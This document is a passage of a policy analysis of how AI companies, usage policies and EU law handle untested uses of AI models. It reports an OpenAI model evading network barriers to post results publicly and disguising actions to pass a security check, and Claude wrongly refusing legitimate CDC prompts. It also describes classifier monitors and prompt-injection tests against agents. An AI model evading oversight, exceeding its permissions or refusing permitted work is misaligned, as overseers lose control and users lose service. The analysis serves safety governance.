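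*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed the lack of monitoring in the July tests to the company having underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had thus based its level of monitoring for an unusual use on a low estimate of the model's ability.

OpenAI's first response to the incident was a form of default-deny. It paused every run of its frontier models on research computers that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon reopened a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. On August 18, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation runs were still waiting to resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and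 kept its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI says these measures were very costly and delayed its research, and it estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches. If monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, and committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model, Astra, at that level for the first time and required stronger safeguards for it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each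 step. Customers partly decide which tools and access the model has, which matters for anyone choosing a default.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, OpenAI argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee, and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

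Then, on November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the stages in detail. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI may pause training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

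The second stage begins when employees start to use the model for their daily work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before this stage begins, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors could catch it misbehaving, partly by replaying records of past work in Codex. The company also monitors all internal use that involves tools.

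In-house use therefore now needs its own clearance. A customer who turns a chatbot into an email assistant needs no new clearance, because both uses belong to the external stage. OpenAI does investigate misuse after release, and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under EU law.

### Anthropic replaced required safeguards with regular reports

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required stricter treatment of a model when evidence was lacking. Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold before treating the model as below that threshold. It also committed to keeping its models' risks acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, requires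 Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic's main reason is that no single company can keep the overall risk low. If it paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It had also found that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future models. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't.

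The old thresholds had also become hard to apply, because they were clear only when a company could prove that a model lacked a capability. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A risk report sets out the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers every model that the company has released to the public. It must also cover a model used only inside Anthropic if the company has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. This always includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale,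 fully autonomous research.

If Anthropic's staff use an unreleased model to draft emails and write code under supervision, Anthropic doesn't have to discuss that model in a report unless it judges the model's risks to be significantly greater than before. If it reaches that judgement between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of the judgement, regardless of when staff started using the model. Staff can use the model before Anthropic publishes the analysis. Anthropic must later explain how it made such decisions and whether they still look reasonable.

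A customer's new use does not trigger anything in this schedule. But a regular report can pick up a change in how people use a model, perhaps six months late, even when the model has not changed. One of Anthropic's thresholds also depends directly on context. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A model can cross this threshold without becoming more capable if its owner gives it more access. Anthropic expects the problem to appear first inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

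The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

| Framework | Reassessment trigger | Result if nobody raises an untested use | Who decides | Use inside the company |
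| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, version 3.1 | A later version whose new abilities could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Allowed if the model is below every capability level | The "appropriate governance function" | No misuse safeguards required; high-risk uses count at the research and misalignment levels |
| OpenAI, version 2, with the 2026 changes | A more capable model, a significant change in deployment conditions, or a move to the next stage | Allowed if the existing reports still reasonably apply | The advisory group on coverage; company leadership on safeguards | A separate review first, then monitoring of all use with tools |
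| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every three to six months; sooner for a much more capable public model or a much riskier internal one | Allowed unless company leadership decides otherwise | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | In the report only if much riskier than earlier models; always for large-scale autonomous research |

All three frameworks therefore let the email assistant start work if the underlying model is below the thresholds. The companies' usage policies or product settings may still prevent it.

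### Is a model that can't cause severe harm safe everywhere?

The default permissions for untested uses rest on the argument that a model unable to cause severe harm is safe in every context. This argument is unusually broad because it is supposed to hold even when the context changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so a company normally has to make a new one for a new context.

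Suppose testers measure the most a model can do towards some severe harm in one context, and find that it falls short of the ability that harm requires. The model then can't cause the harm in any context where it is no more capable than it was in the test, which means wherever users give it no more help than the testers did. To cover better-equipped users, the company can require a safety margin and clear the model only if its measured ability falls short by more than that margin.

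Suppose a company worries about models that can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, so it clears only models that score at least 15 percentage points below that. A model that scores 30% passes. Clearing it is still justified if new tools later raise its score to 45%, which uses up the margin, but was a mistake if they raise it to 55%. The margin is hard to choose because the company has to set it before anyone has invented the tools.

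When a model is far below the threshold, the argument works well. A small model that can't follow a laboratory procedure even with expert help won't be able to do so when a florist uses it to answer email. Running a biological weapons evaluation for every shop that wants to use the model would waste time that testers could better spend on models near the threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, but that it expected this to change soon.

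#### When testers underestimate ability

The first weakness is that evaluations can underestimate a model's abilities. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out those abilities, such as letting the model reason in writing or picking the best of several attempts. The company thought this was unlikely to have made a large difference. OpenAI underestimated its research model in 2026, and that did have consequences.

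*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which criticizes the framework's first version, argues that no small team, however skilled, can draw out everything that the internet will after release, so companies should set their thresholds with that in mind. Version 2 gives a reasonable but partial answer. OpenAI now tests a variant of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best scaffolding available, treats the result as a lower bound, and reconsiders its evaluations as techniques improve. But a lower bound doesn't show how far the model's actual capabilities exceed it, so the advisory group still has to guess.

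#### When the harm is not severe enough to count

OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model can therefore be safe by the framework's standard and still be dangerous to the person whose email it handles. If ten million email assistants each cost somebody $1,000 in a year through mistaken orders and cancelled bookings, the total would be $10 billion, still far below the threshold.

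The companies reply that these frameworks were never meant to cover everything. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that other safety work deals with lesser harms. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on effects on society. This division of labour is fair as long as readers don't take "acceptable risk" in a safety framework to mean that a particular use has been cleared.

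The companies' frameworks also cover different risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk didn't meet its criteria, and now handles it through rules on model behaviour and product use. Google has kept a harmful manipulation threshold that it labels exploratory. An untested use of a persuasive model, such as political canvassing, could therefore fall under Google's framework but not OpenAI's.

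#### When access or propensity matters more than skill

A use can also give a model access it previously lacked. An AI agent needs considerable skill to break into a payroll system from outside, but none if its owner has given it the payroll password. OpenAI's list of possible arguments about a misaligned model includes that the model lacks the ability to carry out tasks autonomously, and that it can't cause harm because its system gives it no channel through which to act. The first argument still applies when the model is used in a new product, but the second stops being true when a customer connects the model to a mailbox.

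Many ordinary failures depend on a model's propensities, not its abilities. Any model that can tidy a mailbox can also empty it, so the owner relies on the model not being inclined to do so. The same is true of severe harms once a model can cause them. Google can accept the risk of a model at its tracked level for misalignment if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that significant harm would require. But that judgement is based on the model's behaviour in particular settings, and Gupta and colleagues found that models which refused harmful requests in chat often acted on them when they had tools.

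### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent evaluation group, examined this claim in its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

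Anthropic's policy already describes grounds like METR's. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic accepts that an early case against sabotage by AI systems may "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. METR's criticism suggests that this second kind of evidence was not yet strong enough to support the claim on its own.

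METR and Anthropic's agreement that the risk is low is therefore less reassuring about the next model than about the current one. If the next model is much more capable, the main reason for that judgment may no longer hold, even if Anthropic uses its models in the same way.

A reassessment trigger should also match the argument behind the permission. An argument from inability can fail when the model improves or when somebody finds a better way to use it. Google's trigger is well suited to detecting model improvements. An argument from propensity can fail when the same model gets new tools, new instructions or less supervision, and a trigger based on new abilities will miss those changes. OpenAI's trigger for deployment conditions comes closest to what is needed, but it depends on someone at OpenAI noticing the change.

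### Who checks the companies' judgement?

In all three frameworks, the company that wants to deploy a model also decides whether it has crossed a threshold, whether a change is significant and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Another review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its main procedures but does not assess the outcomes.

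OpenAI's plan to bring in outside evaluators drew criticism in November 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Access matters for untested uses because an evaluator who sees only the tests a company selected can check those results but can't tell which internal uses those tests left out.

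Competitors' releases can also make these frameworks more permissive. Google is more willing to deploy a model if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

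These comparisons make some sense for misuse, because an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from one more model. They are much weaker when a use goes wrong without anyone misusing the model. If an assistant with access to a company's payroll misdirects the wages, the employees go unpaid whether or not other developers offer equally unreliable assistants.

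## What do usage policies and product settings allow by default?

A company whose safety framework lets a model into every kind of product can still restrict what customers do with it. In its usage policy, the company tells customers which uses it forbids. In the settings of its own products, it decides which actions an AI agent may take without asking. The defaults at these layers can differ, even within one company. Anthropic has published its rules for each of them:

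| Layer at Anthropic | Default for a use that nobody has tested | How Anthropic enforces it | Who can make exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Allowed unless company leadership decides otherwise | Internal decisions and published reports | Company leadership |
| Usage policy | Allowed unless the policy prohibits it | Monitoring, warnings and suspended accounts | Anthropic, in contracts with some governments |
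| Real-time safeguards | Blocked for some work in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences | Software stops the output | Anthropic, for users it has verified |
| Agent settings | Software checks actions that could do damage | Software stops the action | The user or her administrator |

When a customer connects Claude to her mailbox, the framework doesn't require anyone to assess the new use, and the usage policy allows it. But if she uses one of Anthropic's own apps, an automated check may stop Claude from sending a particular message.

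A restriction at one layer can also block a use that the company wants to allow. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic heard of the problem, it worked with the government and its partners to fix it. The agency noticed the wrongful refusals quickly, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted.

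### What the usage policies leave open

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* consists mostly of prohibitions. For example, customers may not use Claude to design weapons, track people without their consent, run scams or suggest decisions in criminal cases. The policy doesn't prohibit email assistants or exclude any whole industry, so customers may start a use that nobody at Anthropic has thought of, as long as it breaks none of the rules. Anthropic says it will update the policy as it learns about unanticipated risks. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

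Some uses are allowed only under conditions. Anthropic lists eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, in which a model's recommendation about an individual counts as high-risk. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. The individual must also be told that AI was involved. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* presented an earlier version of these requirements as applying to consumer-facing uses. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation.

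An email assistant can be used in one of these areas without any change to its tools. Suppose a florist asks her assistant to set next week's shifts and tell the staff. Setting shifts is on Anthropic's employment list, so she has to review the rota before it goes out and tell her employees that AI produced it. If she draws up the rota herself and the assistant only sends it, the requirements don't apply, because the assistant is carrying out a decision she has already made.

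Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are entirely in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. That makes sense because the insurer chose to use the model and bears the cost of wrongly paying a claim, while a wrongful refusal would hurt the claimant.

The conditions are stricter when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone without a person approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the connection to Claude fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or temperature. A heating system like the one in Lappeenranta would need to hold a safe state, because stopping caused the harm there.

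Anthropic has few rules specifically about agents. Customers are responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. An agent that communicates directly with outsiders must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. An email has no chat session or product interface, so the customer would presumably have to put the notice in the message.

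OpenAI also works mainly from a list of prohibitions. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) brought its products under a single set of rules on October 29, 2025. One rule prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in 13 sensitive areas, many of which are also on Anthropic's list. Another prohibits political campaigning, including political canvassing, which OpenAI's safety framework doesn't cover. According to ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*, using OpenAI's services for national security or intelligence work requires the company's prior approval. Such work is therefore denied by default, although the policy otherwise permits whatever it doesn't mention. A separate page, OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, applies the main prohibitions to ChatGPT agent and tells users to follow the relevant laws when they use it for regulated activities.

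As of August 2026, Google had not changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) since December 2024. Google says its general acceptable use policy for cloud customers also covers AI agents, so the existing ban on spam applies to an agent that sends unsolicited mass email. Some unfinished products have extra terms under Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which include a section on Co-Scientist, a research tool made up of several agents.

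The three companies sort uses by the harm they could do and pay little attention to whether anyone has tested them. Anthropic sets the same conditions for a chatbot and a new kind of agent that give the same medical advice, even if testers have examined only the chatbot. For advice and decisions, Anthropic asks for a human reviewer but not a test, so the protection depends on how carefully people review.

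### Which actions an agent takes without asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator chose another setting. In auto mode, software makes most of these approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode sorts actions.

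Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a shop's website. The agent can read and search files immediately, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project folder, because the programmer can review and undo those edits later. Almost every other action goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block it. These actions include running commands, fetching web pages, changing files outside the project and using outside tools.

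The classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it examines the action again with step-by-step reasoning, which allows many harmless actions that the first stage would have blocked. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't mislead the classifier, and tool outputs because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

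When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code prompts the agent to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking the user. Users can also write rules that always allow certain actions. Auto mode keeps the narrow rules but ignores any broad enough to let the agent run any code.

Auto mode leaves internet access on. The classifier checks each web request, and by default it treats only the user's current code repository as trusted. Even a company's own cloud storage counts as external until someone adds it to the settings. For a stricter default, a user can run the agent in a sandbox, where network access and other new abilities have to be set up one by one. Anthropic considers the sandbox safe but laborious to maintain.

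#### A tool the developer has never seen

The programmer might also connect a tool that Anthropic knows nothing about, such as a courier firm's booking service. Auto mode doesn't block the tool outright, but the classifier checks each call against general rules, such as those against causing irreversible loss or sending data to a service the user never mentioned. Another program scans the tool's replies for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

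This is a sensible way to handle an unknown tool, but the classifier may not have enough information to determine what a given call does. If the agent cancels booking 4417, the classifier doesn't have access to the earlier reply that showed whose parcel that was. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness with a similar example, in which the user never named a job and the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up its number or made it up. If the programmer gets tired of blocked bookings and writes a rule that always allows the tool, the classifier no longer checks calls to that tool.

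### Approval fatigue and automatic approval

Anthropic replaced manual approval because many users had stopped reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue. In early 2026, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

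To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both together would have raised the total from 89% to about 90%. Their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

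The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose, so programmers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic also has data from real sessions that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work.

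When Anthropic tested its automatic-approval classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted during employees' work, the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

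Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to attack the system. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agents with instructions hidden in what they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. Auto mode explains little of the Claude result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against those models without any checks. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeating a scenario adds little information, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 4%, not 0.4%.

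Anthropic aimed to make auto mode at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests, and the evidence that it succeeded is fairly strong. But Anthropic has called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People may review better when the agent asks them less often about bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The same concern applies to the human reviewer in Anthropic's usage policy. A clerk who approves hundreds of recommendations a day might be in the testers' position, unlike a doctor who checks one.

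On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Anthropic says it used what it learned from the tests to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. The published tests didn't cover how the automatic check itself performs when someone uses a Claude app to handle email, and a user can't undo a sent email the way a programmer can undo an edit.

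### Opening access in stages

Anthropic introduced auto mode gradually. In March 2026, it offered the mode as a research preview, an early version for users who accept that it is unfinished. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records that Team plan customers got it first, and that business customers and developers were to follow within days. All Claude Code users could turn it on by July 10, and five weeks later it became the default for most individual and team users. Large business customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Each step gave Anthropic more real sessions to study before the next.

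Companies can also choose early users based on who they are. Anthropic lets security professionals and life scientists apply for versions of its products with adjusted safeguards. This differs from a preview because checking who someone is reduces the risk of deliberate misuse but doesn't make the model more reliable, so a verified security researcher's agent can still delete the wrong files. Anthropic did something similar with a whole model in April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing to use its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that Anthropic briefed senior government officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access.

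The smallest first stage usually includes only the company's own staff. Employees can report problems directly to the people who built the model, and the company can cut off their access without breaking a promise to a customer.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes what limited, monitored use of a model can reveal. OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods. In May, it had announced that the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and then let a limited number of employees use the model under monitoring.

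The model then misbehaved in ways that the evaluations hadn't caught. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying until it found a way around. In one internal test, it got past barriers meant to keep it off the internet and posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. In another case, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security check, and its comments to the user disclosed this.

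OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but add up to something no one would have approved. Evaluations made for shorter tasks were unlikely to reveal this because they ended before the model had tried enough alternatives.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It found that models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in real use. It had noticed that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to retain them. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. Finally, it gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

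Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. That judgement seems generous in at least one case, a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out first. Replays also vary, so the model may not have attempted the same actions again. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

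The limits worked as intended. Because few people had access and OpenAI was watching, it could find the problem, switch the model off and repair the safeguards before the model reached any customers. If OpenAI had released the model widely based on the original evaluations, many more people would have been relying on it when the problems appeared, and a pause would have been harder.

A public post went outside the limits. It described a faster way to train a small language model for an open competition. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The leak was useful to them, but if the post had contained confidential data, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

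The case is also weak evidence that a small stage will reveal rare or delayed harm. This misbehaviour was common enough for a limited group to encounter, and it left traces that a monitor could find within a session. A failure that happens once in a million sessions probably wouldn't have appeared, nor would a subtle coding error that causes trouble a year later. OpenAI didn't say how many users or sessions there were, so outsiders can't calculate how rare a failure the trial could have detected. Employees also aren't typical users, because few will try to trick the model and most know more than a customer would about what it can do.

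What OpenAI learned didn't automatically protect its other uses of models either, such as the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

A developer and a customer may disagree about whether a model is ready for a use. In 2026, such a disagreement between Anthropic and the US defence department (now also called the Department of War) reached two federal courts.

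American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department was looser than its public one and permitted, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it couldn't see how the department used the model or shut the model down remotely. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

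The department argued that the government decides what the military does, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Asking permission can also take too long during a military operation. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. The America First Policy Institute similarly objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The department and its cloud providers also evaluated each new version of Claude before operational use, partly with prompts that imitated real work, so the department may have known more than Anthropic about how the model performed on such work.

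On weapons, Anthropic argued that nobody had shown the model to be reliable enough. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits reflected knowledge of how these models behave and fail, and weren't meant to second-guess the department's operational expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

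Anthropic's case against mass surveillance was partly about reliability, because it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better test results could answer the first concern but not the second.

A clause allowing all lawful uses prohibits only what the law prohibits. The law can determine whether the department may use an autonomous weapon, but not whether Claude would pick the right target, so Anthropic had good reason to treat that use as unproven. That doesn't mean Anthropic should make the final decision. Concerns about reliability support a restriction only until someone produces good enough evidence that Claude is reliable, and the developer isn't the only party that could produce or judge that evidence. People near the target,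 who have the most to lose from a mistake, had no part in the negotiation.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. This label lets his department exclude a supplier that it fears could sabotage or subvert its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can just not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

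The courts have so far disagreed. On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. It also found that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that the department could still choose its supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

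On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

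These rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A memorandum Hegseth issued in January requires every department contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Such a contract permits an untested military use unless the law forbids it, and the department has to judge for itself whether the model is ready.

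## What does AI law require before a system is put to a new use?

A contract that allows any lawful use leaves the limits to the law. The broadest AI law is the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026. It requires an assessment before only some uses. Like the companies' usage policies, it sorts uses by the harm they could do, so a use isn't restricted just because no one has tested it. In the United States, California makes developers publish information about their largest models, and the White House budget office limits how federal agencies may use AI.

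### How the EU AI Act sorts uses

The Act places most duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A company that sells a finished email assistant is a provider, and a florist who buys it for her business is a deployer. If the florist builds the assistant herself on somebody else's model, she is probably its provider, because *Article 3*, a page on the EU's AI Act Service Desk help site, defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use.

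According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, EU law bans nine practices, including social scoring and recognising employees' emotions at work. It sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" uses and disclosure rules for some others. Most remaining uses need no assessment under the Act.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check under existing EU law. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, such as education, employment and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that this list is exhaustive and that only a formal legal act can change it. The Commission must review the list every year. Until it adds a new kind of use, the Act permits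 that use by default, and providers can offer it without an assessment even if nobody has ever tested it.

Whether a use is high-risk depends heavily on context. Comparing a CV with a vacancy is high-risk when an employer asks an AI system to do it and score the applicant, but not when the applicant asks a system to do it and suggest improvements.

#### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Authorities look for it in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents, so the provider partly decides which rules apply by how it describes the system there.

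Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk category. Anthropic and OpenAI make human review a main condition for using their models in sensitive decisions, but under the Act human oversight is only one of the requirements for a high-risk system.

Providers can exempt a listed system if it does only certain limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. For example, a program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of qualifications can be exempt, but not if it chooses the qualifications itself. The provider makes this judgement, documents it before selling the system, and registers the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their likely performance at work, can't be exempted. Ranking job applicants is therefore always high-risk. Dividing the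 work among several AI agents doesn't change this, because the European Commission would assess agents that together produce a shortlist as one system.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour may bring about. The provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended purpose. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking warehouse applicants should expect some employers to try it on office jobs. This duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so the provider of an ordinary assistant doesn't have to study what happens when customers misuse it for hiring, however predictable that is.

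### Who assesses a high-risk system?

High-risk uses are legal under the Act, although other laws may prohibit some of them. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and then carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system complies. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*.

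| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it | When the rules start to apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
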